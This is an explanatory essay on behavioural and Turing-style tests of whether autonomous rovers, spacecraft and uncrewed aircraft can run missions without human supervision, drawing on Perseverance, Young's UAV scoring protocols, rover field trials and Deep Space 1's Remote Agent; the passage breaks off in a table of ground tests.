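# Behavioural tests of whether an AI system can run a robotic or space mission without human supervision

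## What it takes to run a mission without human supervision

In a behavioural test of mission autonomy, engineers use what a spacecraft, rover or drone does to judge whether it can carry out its mission with nobody directing it. The test may take place in a computer simulation, on a glacier or in flight, and may compare the machine with a person doing the same work. Interest in these tests comes from distance and cost. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars and hours to reach the outer planets, and a mission run by hand needs a team of specialists for as long as it lasts. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025), which proposes a way to approve robots that would build on the Moon, reports that a ground crew has supervised every space mission to date and that designers left room for human intervention in nearly all of them.

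### One day of a Mars rover

The routine of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, fairly illustrates what people do for a robot that already drives itself. It follows the Martian day, or sol, of about 24.6 hours.

Work on Earth starts with data from the sol that has just ended, which the rover sends home through spacecraft orbiting Mars. A downlink team checks the rover's condition and whether each activity ran as intended, while the day's planners hold a kickoff meeting. NASA's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC*, an account of the person who takes notes at these meetings, describes the next steps. Scientists choose and name their targets during about two hours of plan development. A second meeting follows, by which time the team usually knows whether the previous day's plan worked. The team then checks that the new plan leaves enough battery power and sends the most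 important data first, and holds a last review. The whole process takes about six hours. It is that fast only because other people have already prepared the outline, in strategic plans that look two or three months ahead, according to *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), and in a rougher schedule for the next three to five sols. *COCPIT*, by Deliz, Connell and colleagues, describes that schedule and the planning software. *The Cyborg Astrobiologist* records that planning one sol for the twin rovers of 2004, Spirit and Opportunity, took 17 hours at first and four to five by that July.

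Engineers then turn the plan into commands, which can run to hundreds or even thousands of lines for a complex activity. They simulate the drive on a model of the terrain and check the commands against the flight rules, which are restrictions meant to keep the rover safe. They also mark zones on the map that the rover must not enter, because some hazards do not show in the shape of the ground and the onboard software cannot detect them. Verma, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*, explain that the signal delay typically leaves at most one opportunity per sol to send all this to the rover.

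NASA's *Space Communications* puts the one-way signal delay between Earth and Mars at about four minutes when the planets are closest and about 24 when they are farthest apart. The upper figure is slightly high. McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated a maximum of about 22 minutes in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, and dividing NASA's own maximum distance of 250 million miles by the speed of light gives the same result. With either maximum, a controller who saw a rover heading for a ditch could wait about three-quarters of an hour between sending a question and receiving the answer.

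The rover executes the plan alone. While it moves, its software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second, maps the ground ahead and can choose a path around obstacles. Since October 2023 the rover has also managed part of its own timetable. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes the onboard planner, which moves activities earlier or later when a task overruns or the battery holds more charge than people had predicted. By 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols. People still do the daily planning, which takes an average of 6.5 hours with the new system in use, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025). The team assured its scientists that the planner would adjust only the times of their activities, not the content.

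### The jobs a machine would have to take over

Frank's (2019) survey of NASA's work on automating human spaceflight, *Artificial Intelligence*, divides what flight controllers do during a mission into four functions. Monitoring means determining what state the spacecraft is in. Planning means deciding what it will do and when. Execution means determining which activity comes next and how the last one turned out. Fault management means determining whether something is wrong, what it is and what it affects. A machine that works alone needs all four. It must also be able to recover from a fault well enough to continue the mission, and to recognise when it should stop and ask for help, both of which the list covers only briefly.

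Even a modest mission can involve many measurements, possible faults and plan steps. Frank describes software that ran a simulated, uncrewed space habitat through a 55-minute eclipse. It monitored 208 measurements, could detect and respond to 159 faults, and handled plans of 312 steps. The team evaluated it in eight scenarios, so nearly all of the more than 12,000 possible pairs of faults went untested. The equivalent fault model for NASA's Orion capsule contained about 5,000 faults.

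Diagnosing a fault is harder than detecting it because the symptom may be far from the cause. Perseverance once rebooted unexpectedly in the middle of a drive. The reboot was easy to detect, but engineers on Earth had to trace it to a race condition in the flight software, a bug that appears only when two processes finish in an unlucky order. A rover without a ground team would have had to find the error in its own program, or at least a way to work around it.

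Asking for help may be harder than it looks. Perseverance does it in a simple way. If its navigation software can find no safe path, it raises a fault and ends the drive, which its operators regard as a normal and useful outcome. But the machine has to detect that it is in difficulty, and people have to be able to see the difficulty too. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, warn that decisions made on board can hide anomalies, so the ground team must reconstruct what the spacecraft did and why before it can tell whether the spacecraft is healthy. Help is also sometimes unavailable. NASA's 2019 requirements for Gateway, a planned station near the Moon, called for up to 21 days of operation with no crew aboard and no contact with the ground.

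### Safe mode and where it fails

A spacecraft that has a fault it cannot handle usually enters safe mode, in which it stops its mission, keeps itself powered and in contact, and waits for instructions. *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (Cancro, 2010), a history of the systems built at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes a simple trigger used on the Advanced Composition Explorer, a solar observatory launched in 1997. The spacecraft carried 64 if–then rules. Its software scanned them at regular intervals, compared a sensor reading with a limit, and issued a command once the reading had been out of bounds for a set number of scans. Later spacecraft needed more and longer rules, and coordinating them so that all the subsystems ended up safe together took far more testing than the designers had expected.

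Safe mode gives people time to diagnose a fault, so it works wherever a delay does little harm. A rover parked on level ground, for example, can wait for days. Operators even use safe mode deliberately when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts radio contact for two to three weeks.

A capsule falling through the Martian atmosphere cannot pause in this way, and its descent would be over before help could arrive from Earth. Spaceflight Now's *What to expect during Perseverance’s landing on Mars* (2021) listed seven minutes from entry to touchdown. Mars was then 204 million kilometres away, so a signal took a little over 11 minutes to reach Earth. By the time controllers could receive the first sign that the capsule had entered the atmosphere, the rover would have landed or crashed about four minutes earlier. The gap was wider for the Curiosity rover in 2012, when the descent also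 took seven minutes but a signal took 14, as Palca (2012) reported. Curiosity also lost its direct link to Earth halfway down because the planet's rotation carried the landing site out of view, according to JPL's *Mars in a Minute (Or Two)*.

Entering orbit poses a similar problem. An arriving spacecraft must fire its engine at a particular time, for long enough that the planet's gravity can capture it. If a fault response shuts the engine down and the spacecraft waits for instructions, it flies past the planet. In such phases the software has to keep the essential activity going despite the fault and drop whatever it can do without. In one of Castano and colleagues' scenarios for a notional Neptune mission, power use rises unexpectedly during an engine burn, and the fault software interrupts a camera observation and reschedules it. Cancro noted in 2010 that fault responses had historically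 put a spacecraft into a safe state, and argued that in future they must return it to work.

### Autonomy, competence and reliability

A robot that acts without human help may still need that help to complete its mission, so autonomy is distinct from operational competence and reliability. Autonomy is the degree to which a system makes and carries out mission decisions without human input, and engineers have developed various scales for grading it. Operational competence is the ability to achieve a mission's goals within its limits of safety, resources and authority, including when equipment fails. Reliability is the probability that a system performs as required over a stated mission and set of conditions.

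*Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020 Robotic Operations* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) gives a good example of the difference, from Perseverance's drives in 2022. On sol 548 the rover set out on a 200-metre drive and stopped after 20 metres, at a sandy ripple it had crossed without trouble four months before. It stopped because its cameras had measured 65.5% slip, which means it covered only about a third of the distance expected from its wheel turns, and its operators had set the limit at 60%. On sol 551 they raised the limit to 90%, but the rover stopped again because they had not changed a second limit, on average slip over a longer stretch. For sol 555 they changed the whole set of slip limits, and the rover crossed the ripple and drove 237 metres that day.

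The rover was autonomous during all of these drives. Nobody steered it, and on the first two it halted itself, as its rules required. But it lacked the competence to judge whether that much slip on that ripple meant danger or only slow progress, and to set new limits accordingly. People with experience of earlier rovers in sand made that judgement.

Reliability is a separate matter, and one stop is not enough to measure it. Over the first 562 sols, 148 of 169 planned drives finished successfully, 15 ended in an unexpected fault, and six never began for reasons unrelated to driving. The success rate was therefore about 91% of the drives attempted, which is good for a rover with a team on Earth to sort out the failures each morning. If each unexpected fault ended the mission and the drives were independent, the chance of completing ten in a row would be about 38%. Even that figure overstates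 the rover's own reliability, because people picked the routes and set the limits for every drive counted.

### Judging a machine by what it does

A behavioural test judges a system by what it does in given situations, without using knowledge of how it works inside. Engineers can also use other evidence. Chien's colleagues, for instance, used the structure of the onboard planner's algorithm to prove that it always finishes its calculation, which no number of successful runs could have proved. But a behavioural test applies to any system, including one whose workings nobody can interpret, and a person and a machine can take the same test.

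The best-known proposal of this kind is the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In its first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing, so that appearance and voice don't give them away. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He offered this as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. A Turing-style test of a mission system still makes a comparison with a human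 doing the same task, through blind rating or a score, but it replaces the conversation with a job such as planning a sol (a Martian day) or recovering a failing spacecraft.

### From simulation to flight

Engineers usually start in simulation, where the software controls a computer model of the spacecraft and its surroundings, and where they can run many trials. Next they run the same software on the flight processor, the slow, radiation-resistant computer that will fly, to find out whether it still makes decisions in time. The designers of Perseverance's planner saved computation by not having it reconsider earlier choices within a schedule. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real flight components exchange signals with a simulation that responds to the system's actions. A physical analogue is a place on Earth that resembles the destination in some useful respect, such as the Athabasca Glacier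 in Canada, where JPL tested a robot intended for icy moons in 2022 and 2023. Flight tests come last and are often limited in scope. At any of these stages, testers may use fault injection, deliberately causing or simulating a failure to see how the system responds.

Perseverance's planner went through most of this, though not in strict order. Its developers did most of their checking in software simulation and ran whole plans on a testbed with the flight computer. Between May and July 2023 they let it control the rover on Mars, at first for about 30 minutes with dummy activities that moved no mechanisms, and by the third trial for an entire sol of real work. They held the full dress rehearsal on the testbed afterwards, in August, with staff planning each day from the previous day's results.

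### Four views of what such tests can show

People disagree about how far a series of tests like this can justify leaving a machine unsupervised. Some would compare the system with human operators on the same tasks, because human performance is already the accepted standard for missions. Others would rely on its record in real missions, and extend its authority as it succeeds in flight. Sceptics argue that serious failures are so rare, and the possible conditions so many, that no feasible amount of testing could show enough reliability. A fourth view is that tests can support the decision only if the system also has built-in limits and checks, such as runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors the controller and blocks or replaces any command that would break a set limit.

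## The case for comparing the machine with human operators

Space agencies come to trust the people who run missions largely by watching them work, first in simulators and then under supervision. If a machine does the same job at least as well in the same conditions, an agency would seem to have the same grounds for trusting it. The comparison also gives testers a pass mark, which is otherwise hard to choose. For example, they can measure how well a rover's human drivers handle a jammed wheel and require the machine to do at least as well.

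Larry Young, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, developed the most detailed proposal along these lines. It covers uncrewed helicopters and other uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs), and parts of it rely on what can be seen in the way a vehicle flies.

### Young's test for uncrewed aircraft

Young (2007), in *Feasibility of Turing-Style Tests for Autonomous Aerial Vehicle "Intelligence"*, expected that buyers would soon have to choose between rival autonomous aircraft and would need a measure of intelligence that they could test. He set four requirements for a good one:

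- It should be intuitive, so that engineers and customers both grasp the idea behind it and accept it.
- Its results should be generalisable and predictable. A score from a few tests should hold on a wider set, and the testers should be able to account for whatever influences it.
- It may be specific to one field, such as aircraft, but it should work across the whole of that field.
- It should have a graduated scale, because he considered a bare yes or no inadequate for aircraft.

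He found weaknesses in the alternatives. Some engineers estimated intelligence from the number of sensors or lines of code, reasoning that a more complex machine is more capable. Others relied on competitions such as the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But a vehicle may do well there only because its builders tailored it to that course.

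In Young's test, people and the machine fly the same tasks, in simulation or real flight. He suggests drawing the tasks from the US Army's handling standard for military helicopters, and lists 19 manoeuvres from it, including hovering, landing on a slope and flying a slalom. The aircraft would repeat several of them in poor visibility or with a failed system. He counts an aircraft as piloted if a person makes continuous control inputs, from the cockpit or the ground. An aircraft that receives only high-level commands is at least semi-autonomous. By that definition, most UAVs flying in 2007 were piloted.

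The simplest version follows Turing closely. An expert observer, who does not know who or what is flying, marks each task on a checklist as "piloted" or "autonomous". The machine passes if the observer marks most of its tasks as piloted. The observer can also interrupt the script at any moment to trigger a failure or change the flight plan. This is one of the design's best features, because a program can get through a scripted flight by reproducing the right manoeuvres in order, but has to make a decision when a failure comes at an unscheduled moment. The observer can still only trigger failures that he or she can think of and that the simulator can represent.

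A checklist with a majority rule gives only a pass or a fail, which breaks Young's fourth requirement. He therefore proposed four protocols that produce a numerical score.

### From blind ratings to a fly-off

Young called the simplest protocol "Observational Only". A panel of pilots and UAV operators watches a random series of tasks, of which people fly half and the machine flies half. The panel rates each task from 1 to 4 according to who or what seems to be in control:

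- 1 for a semi-autonomous system, with a person making some of the high-level decisions;
- 2 for a fully autonomous system;
- 3 for an inexperienced pilot;
- 4 for an experienced pilot.

Young admitted that one could argue for swapping the bottom two. Only the ratings of the machine's own tasks count towards its score:

score = (1 + *L*) × *a* × (sum of ratings) ÷ (4 × *N*)

Here *N* is the number of tasks rated and *L* is the aircraft's declared level of autonomy. Young bases *L* on how much of an operator's time the aircraft takes up, from 0, where the aircraft needs the operator's full attention, to 5. The constant *a* sets the range of the scale. Young plots the formula with *a* = 1.666, which gives 10 points to an aircraft at level 5 whose flying every judge took for an experienced pilot's. An aircraft at level 4 with a mean rating of 2.6 would score 5 × 1.666 × 2.6 ÷ 4, or about 5.4.

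The declared level affects the score as strongly as the judges do. If every judge correctly identifies a level 5 aircraft as fully autonomous and gives it a 2, it scores 5. A level 2 aircraft also scores 5 if every judge mistakes its flying for that of an experienced pilot. Young includes the level on the grounds that a more autonomous aircraft needs more intelligence to complete its missions. But a buyer who saw only a score of 5 could not tell whether the aircraft flew like an expert and needed substantial supervision, or flew like a machine and needed hardly any.

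Another problem with blind ratings is that a sluggish helicopter looks clumsy whoever flies it. In the "Active Participation" protocol, the judges first fly the aircraft by remote control and rate how hard each task is. They use the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots have used since 1969 to rate how well an aircraft handles, from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for an aircraft that goes out of control during the task. The formula then gives more weight to the harder tasks. Suppose the judges give a hover a handling rating of 2 and a slope landing a 6, and later rate the machine 4 on the hover and 2 on the landing. The machine's plain average is 3, but its weighted average is 2.5 because the landing counts three times as much as the hover.

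The "Benchmarked" protocol adds a generic aircraft model, which the testers keep as a fixed standard and which the judges evaluate on the same tasks. The formula becomes

score = (1 + *L*) × *a* ÷ (4 × *N*) × (*g* ÷ *h*) × sum of (*H* × *T* ÷ *G*)

where *T* is the judges' rating of who was flying a task, *H* is the Cooper-Harper rating of the test aircraft on that task and *G* is the rating of the generic one. The averages of *H* and *G* over all tasks are *h* and *g*, and their ratio keeps the weights close to 1 overall. A task therefore counts for more if the test aircraft handles unusually badly in it. Setting every *G* to 1 gives the formula for Active Participation, and setting every *H* to 1 as well gives the one for Observational Only.

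All three of these protocols reward the machine for looking like a pilot. The fourth, which Young called the "Fly-Off", measures results. People and the machine fly the same missions, and the organisers calculate the average success of each by criteria suited to the mission. With *s*A for the machine's average and *s*P for the people's, the formula is

score = (1 + *L*) × *c* × (1 − e^(−*d* × *s*A ÷ *s*P))

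where *c* and *d* are constants that the testers choose. The score rises with the ratio of machine success to human success and gradually levels off. The machine passes outright if it matches or beats the people on average mission success and on handling. Since both fly the same aircraft, a poor airframe holds both back and largely cancels out of the ratio. The organisers also have to watch how much the operators do. If someone handles the controls more than the declared level of autonomy allows, they must discard some of the runs or lower the level.

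Young thought the Fly-Off was perhaps the best of the four tests for missions with complicated decisions and a lot of uncertainty, which describes most space missions. The ratio is 1 whether the machine and the human operators both succeed 95% of the time or both succeed 20% of the time, so he would also look at the two averages. If both are low, the aircraft itself may be wrong for the mission. Unlike a fixed pass mark, a human baseline gives the testers some idea of whether a failed scenario was hard or the machine was bad at it.

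### How many judgements a blind test needs

Young did not say how many ratings a panel should give, but standard statistics provide an estimate. Measuring how often judges correctly identify the machine, to within 10 percentage points and with 95% confidence, takes at most about 96 independent judgements (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1²). This worst case occurs when the judges are right about half the time. If ten judges watch the same landing, their judgements are not independent because they all see the same telltale wobble, so they provide much less information than judgements of ten separate landings.

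People fly half of the tasks, so collecting 96 judgements of the machine takes about 192 judgements in all. These give one overall figure for how well judges recognise the machine. Getting the same precision for each of the 19 helicopter manoeuvres would take about 3,650 judgements, and the testers still would not have measured how often the machine fails.

A small test also favours the machine. With ten judgements, at least nine must be correct to rule out guessing at the usual 5% significance level. Experts who can spot the machine 70% of the time would reach nine in only about 15% of tests. In the other 85%, the developer could truthfully announce that experts had not identified the machine significantly more often than chance. A claim that nobody could tell the difference therefore means little without the number of judgements.

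### Other Turing-style tests for vehicles and robots

Other engineers had the same idea. Young cites Mehra and Prasanth, who in 2003 proposed measuring the autonomy of UAVs by modelling their human operators. He also cites *A Turing Test for UAV Operations* by Duke, Vanderpool and Duke, a paper for a US Air Force conference on testing in February 2007, three weeks after he presented his own. Ballantyne, in *A Turing Test for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, wanted to use such a test to decide which unmanned aircraft may fly in ordinary national airspace. An experienced pilot would invent situations, from a simple take-off to a conflict between several aircraft, and guess from the responses whether a person or a computer was flying.

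Michael Zillich of the Vienna University of Technology proposed a similar test for robots on the ground in a position paper, published in the 2012 symposium proceedings *Revisiting Turing and His Test* (Müller and Ayesh). Zillich complained that robot demonstrations were impressive but impossible to compare. He asked whether a robot that flips pancakes is smarter than one that plays pool, and concluded that nobody would ever know. In his test, the robot either runs itself or takes its commands from a hidden human tele-operator. An interrogator sets it a task, such as fetching an object, and obstructs it with cables on the floor, a closed glass door and a person who refuses to move. The interrogator then has to say whether the robot or the human was in control.

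The tele-operator works only from the robot's sensor data, which may be no more than a laser rangefinder and bumpers. This makes the comparison fair, because a person who could see the room would win by seeing more, and the test would not measure judgement. The same rule would work for a spacecraft, whose operators also know only what its instruments send them.

Zillich also kept two scores separate. One is the percentage of runs in which the robot completes its task, and the other depends on how often interrogators mistake the robot for the tele-operator or the reverse. A robot can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by finishing every task in an obviously mechanical way, or by getting stuck where a person would. The test gets harder in stages, starting in a clean, static simulated room, then adding unforeseen obstacles and changing light, and then moving to a real mock-up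 of the same rooms. Zillich expected many robots to get through the first stage and then give themselves away with stupid mistakes, such as staying trapped next to an obvious way out. He considered the better robot vacuum cleaners of 2012 already intelligent at cleaning, because a person steering one by remote control would generally do no better. The proposal needed much more realistic simulators than those available at the time, with details such as lens flare and people who talk to the robot.

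In 2022, a group at Carnegie Mellon University applied the idea to a working system, an AI pilot for small airports without a control tower. Pilots at these airports announce their positions and intentions by radio and coordinate among themselves. The software listened to the radio, predicted what the other aircraft would do and made its own announcements in a synthetic voice. The researchers trained it on traffic they had recorded at two airports near Pittsburgh. In Robohub's *Autonomous Flight Demo with CMU AirLab #ICRA2022 with Sebastian Scherer* (2022), Scherer, one of the project's leaders, described the goal as a Turing test for pilots, in which a pilot could not tell that the other aircraft had no human at the controls.

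Human-like behaviour has a practical purpose here because pilots in a shared traffic pattern stay safe by predicting one another. An aircraft that flies efficiently but strangely is therefore dangerous. The evidence was thin, however. In the demonstration, one person in a simulator and the AI in another converged on the same runway, and the AI cut in ahead because it predicted that it would arrive first. It flew a low approach and did not land. The team had recorded traffic with up to six aircraft but had tested only one person against one AI. Aerospace Testing International reported that August that the AI had yet to fly a real aircraft. Jean Oh, another member of the team, said they believed it could "eventually" pass the Turing test.

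This reason for acting like a human mostly does not apply to a lone spacecraft near Neptune. There is no one nearby to reassure, although people on Earth have to make sense of its decisions afterwards.

### A rover and its scientists at the same site

Field tests in the American desert have compared machine and human direction of a rover without asking anyone to guess which was in charge. *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration* (Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of Zoë, a solar-powered rover from Carnegie Mellon, at two sites in Arizona and one in Utah. The task was to work out how the rocks at each site had formed.

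The rover chose its own stops using what the researchers call a hypothesis map. Scientists had divided each site into units of similar ground and given each unit a probability for each of six possible origins, such as deposits from rivers and lakes, volcanic activity, or alteration by hot water. At each stop the rover measured the light reflected by the ground. Its software identified the minerals, looked up which origins could have produced them and updated the probabilities. The rover then drove to the most uncertain spot within 50 metres, or 100 metres in one variant.

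The team compared three ways of exploring:

- Under human direction, five scientists chose the stops from a remote centre, spent hours on the data from each one and ordered further measurements before the rover moved on.
- Under rover direction, the rover chose its own stops and route. In Utah it reported to the scientists only at the end of the day.
- In joint exploration, planetary scientists playing astronauts worked alongside the rover. In Utah two of them walked their own route while the rover explored by itself, with a few agreed meeting points.

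A geologist from outside the science team surveyed each site to provide a reference answer. The researchers published hourly figures for the Utah site, Yellow Cat Flat:

| | Human direction | Rover direction, 50 m search | Rover direction, 100 m search | Joint exploration (rover only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation | 20.9 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 12.5 |
| Stops per hour | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
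| Distance per hour (km) | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Readings per hour from the spectrometer on the mast | 12.4 | 42.9 | 92.7 | 18.5 |

The rover worked much faster when it didn't have to wait for the scientists. In the 50-metre search it took about three and a half times as many readings per hour. The distance it covered per hour rose by about half in the 50-metre search and roughly doubled in the 100-metre search, so Noe Dobrea and colleagues' statement that it roughly doubled is true only of the latter. The 100-metre search left out several of the slower close-up measurements. In the joint trial, technical problems kept the rover from moving for long periods, while the two astronauts covered 0.6 kilometres an hour and collected about two samples an hour.

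The extra data did not change the answer. Both the scientists and the rover moved towards the correct interpretation, and the rover's probabilities settled after 10 to 20 measurements. The outside geologist concluded that rivers and lakes had laid down the rocks, and that mild heat and soil formation had later altered some of them. The rover correctly ranked rivers, lakes or seas as the most likely origin of the units it visited. The scientists described sediment being laid down first, then altered by hot water and mild metamorphism. The rover's map could not represent this sequence, although it gave some of the later processes a probability of 10–20% in many units.

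These results are better evidence of the effect of waiting than of the quality of the rover's decisions. The same science team took part in every trial, always starting with human direction, so it knew more about the site each time. The researchers limited this effect by fixing the rover's initial map before the first trial. They also meant to keep the number of stops equal under human and rover direction, but the published rates imply about 10 stops in one case and 41 in the other. The scientists had also written the hypotheses that the rover tested.

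The rover made a more worrying error in the first season in Arizona. Its lookup table linked kaolinite, a common clay mineral, to hot water but not to soil formation, which can also produce it. The rover found kaolinite repeatedly and drew the wrong conclusion every time. It did not slow down or behave oddly, so an observer watching it drive and measure would have had no reason for concern. The researchers concluded that one more round of review by scientists would have exposed the mistake, and that such reviews between command cycles are critical to this way of exploring.

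### What a pilot's licence takes for granted

Supporters of comparing machines with human operators can point to how pilots are examined. An examiner watches a candidate fly for a short time, tests a small fraction of what could go wrong, and then lets that person carry passengers. It may seem unfair to require more of a machine that does equally well in the same examination.

A flight examiner also relies on abilities that go untested because practically everyone has them. Any candidate can recognise a child on a runway, understand an unusual request over the radio, notice a smell of burning, and feel uneasy when something isn't right. The flight test covers the special skills that people lack until they are trained. A machine may have all of the special skills and none of the common ones, in which case the same score is much weaker evidence of how it will do on everything else.

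The US Navy makes this reliance explicit. Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, describe the qualification of a naval pilot as a "trust process". A pilot has to log flying hours and show competence in procedures, but the commanding officer signs only after coming to trust the pilot's judgement in unplanned situations. The aircraft's certificate then assumes that such a pilot is in charge.

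To see how a machine would perform, the three engineers examined flight data from a UH-1 helicopter whose software chose its own landing spots in unprepared terrain. In six scripted test flights between December 2017 and January 2018, all with a safety pilot on board, the helicopter made 33 autonomous landings with no safety problem, more than the 25 the engineers had set as a pass mark. It also passed its tests on the size and slope of the landing area and on avoiding obstacles. When a member of the test team drove a golf cart into the landing area, the software broke off the approach and flew an escape route.

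But on the first of those flights, the software chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Both spots met every requirement in the program, but the safety pilot took over and picked better ones. The software stopped searching as soon as it found a valid spot, whereas a human pilot would have known without being told that some valid spots are worse than others. Costello and colleagues concluded that the system could do the job under controlled conditions but lacked a pilot's judgement when it met obstacles, combined malfunctions or changes in the environment that its programmers had not anticipated.

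A supporter of Young's approach could reply that testers should examine the common abilities too, once they know that a machine may lack them. This helps, and any sensible list would now include the road and the bystanders. But nobody has a complete list of what people know, and testers tend to discover an item when a machine gets it wrong. The comparison can also favour the machine. An examiner assumes that a pilot who flies well at ten in the morning will fly worse after a night without sleep, but software does not get tired. An examination designed for people is therefore a poor guide to how a machine will behave outside the examination, though this doesn't show that the machine is less safe.

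### Where equal performance can mislead

Young's blind protocols can miss a bad decision if the aircraft is flown well. Most of the clues he lists that might reveal a machine concern movement: slowness, unsteadiness, abrupt changes of attitude, and straight lines where a person would fly a curve. Only a few, such as poor awareness of hazards and the wrong response to a change of plan, concern decisions. None of the three blind formulas includes mission success. A machine that flew to the wrong valley as smoothly as a veteran pilot could earn a 4 from every judge who didn't know which valley was the right one. A spacecraft may have no visible flying style. The judge would see commands and telemetry, and could assess them only by working out what the spacecraft should have done.

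The opposite error is to penalise good behaviour because no person would behave that way. A controller that corrects for a gust within milliseconds, or holds a course to the centimetre, is immediately recognisable as a machine, so its designers would have to make it perform worse to pass. Turing accepted in 1950 that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes to pass for a person. In his sample conversation, it waits half a minute before adding two numbers and then gets the sum wrong. Such mistakes are harmless in a parlour game but unacceptable in a lander. Zillich's separate scores reduce the problem because the robot gets full credit for finishing the task, however odd its behaviour looks. The Fly-Off removes the problem except in its handling ratings.

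The Fly-Off can also hide a serious weakness because it averages results across missions. In a set of 100 simulated missions, for example, ten might include a stuck thruster. The human team succeeds in 85 of the 90 ordinary missions and five of the ten with the fault. The machine succeeds in all 90 ordinary missions and fails all ten with the fault. Each has 90 successes, so the ratio is 1 and the machine passes. An agency that flew it would have a system that could not survive a stuck thruster, and the score would not show this. Reporting results separately for each type of fault would reveal the problem, but would require enough runs of each type.

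For distant missions, the testers also have to decide which people to compare the machine with. Near Neptune, the realistic alternative is a team on Earth that waits hours for each signal, and a mediocre machine could beat that team simply by avoiding the delay. A crew with instant access to the spacecraft would be much harder to beat, but no such crew will exist. An agency can use the first comparison to learn whether the machine would improve the mission, while the second comes closer to showing whether the machine is as competent as a good operator. Both are worth knowing, and a machine could easily pass one test and fail the other.

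Young answered some objections and conceded others. He told philosophers who deny that a Turing test can detect thinking that they were missing the point, because he wanted an empirical measure of performance and was content to leave the philosophy to them. Ballantyne makes a similar reply to critics who object that a machine could pass by looking up stored answers, or that following rules is not the same as understanding. He responds that a flying test covers a limited range of topics and needs only to establish that the machine acts intelligently. Both replies work against doubts about machine thought, but they do not help with the stuck thruster or the bystanders near the landing spot, which are failures of performance.

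Young also considered the complaint that his blind ratings don't separate the aircraft from its sensors and software. His later protocols separate them to some extent, and he added that combining them is not necessarily a fault, because customers buy the whole aircraft. He also suggested that birds and insects might be a better benchmark than human operators for aircraft that are very small or flap their wings.

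His most important concession is that the test becomes less satisfactory as a measure on its own as missions demand more sophisticated planning. He suggested adding measures based on the system's design, such as the number of its sensors or the length of its program, but neither of these shows whether its plans are any good. He also suggested adding harder and more complex tasks to the test. That is the better remedy, but the test would lose much of its appeal because the results would take much longer to judge. An experienced pilot can judge a landing in a minute, whereas a team of specialists takes more than six hours to prepare a single day's plan for Perseverance, and someone would have to do comparable work to find out whether a machine's plan was as good.

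## The case for trusting a record of real missions

One reason to judge an autonomous system by its record in real missions is that specialists don't have to grade its plans. Once a spacecraft has carried out a plan, it is clear whether the pictures arrived, or whether the rover reached the end of its route or got stuck on the way.

A stronger reason is that only a mission contains the real environment. A simulator includes only what its builders thought to add, and even a good physical analogue differs from the destination in ways nobody can fully list. In flight, the software must cope with dust, radiation, ageing batteries and the actual timing of messages between its own parts. On this view, an agency should first give a new system a job in which failure would do little harm, watch it closely, and extend its authority as it keeps succeeding. NASA already treats equipment this way, reserving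 the top grade on its nine-step scale of technology readiness for systems that have worked in a real mission.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in October 1998 to try out 12 new technologies, including an ion engine, which produces a weak thrust for days at a time, and Remote Agent, a program from NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Remote Agent took over much of the spacecraft in May 1999. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives the developers' account. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they gave Remote Agent goals, such as thrusting for at most 12 hours or spending an hour a day finding the spacecraft's position, and the program worked out the commands.

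The spacecraft's planner turned the goals into a schedule. The spacecraft had to photograph asteroids to find its position, so the planner got a list of suitable ones from the navigation software, scheduled the pictures and added the turns needed to point the camera. It built the schedule by trial and error, undoing earlier choices when they left no workable schedule.

The executive carried out the schedule by breaking each task into smaller steps and finally into single commands. It also maintained the conditions the plan required. If a device had to be on for an hour and went off after ten minutes, the executive would try to switch it on again.

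A component called Livingstone diagnosed faults. It held a general description of how each switch, valve and sensor behaves when it works and when it is broken. It calculated which combination of working and broken parts was consistent with the commands sent and the readings received. The broken parts could include the sensors themselves. If the spacecraft drifted off its heading, for example, Livingstone could infer that one of two thruster valves had stuck shut. It could not determine which one, but the same change of control mode solved the problem in either case.

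Remote Agent therefore attempted all four functions that Frank lists for flight controllers, though only for part of the spacecraft. It commanded the engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control and some power switches. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe a "safety net", a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection that would shut Remote Agent off completely.

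### Three thousand runs on the ground

The team had several testbeds, and the realistic ones were slow and in heavy demand. On one that used spare flight hardware, the engineers managed ten tests in four weeks. On a workstation, they could run a six-day mission in less than an hour. Bernard and colleagues list the formal tests over six months:

| Testbed | What it contained | Maximum speed | Tests |
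|---|---|---|---|
| Unix workstation | Simple simulation | 35 times real time | 269 (planner only), on each of six software releases |
| "Babybed" | Simple simulation, different processor | 7 times real time | More than 300, on each of six releases |
| "Papabed" | Flight-type processor and detailed simulation | Real time | 10, once |
| "Hotbench" | Spare flight hardware and detailed simulation | Real time | 10, on each of two releases |
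| Deep Space 1 testbed | Spare flight hardware and detailed simulation | Real time | 2, on the final release |

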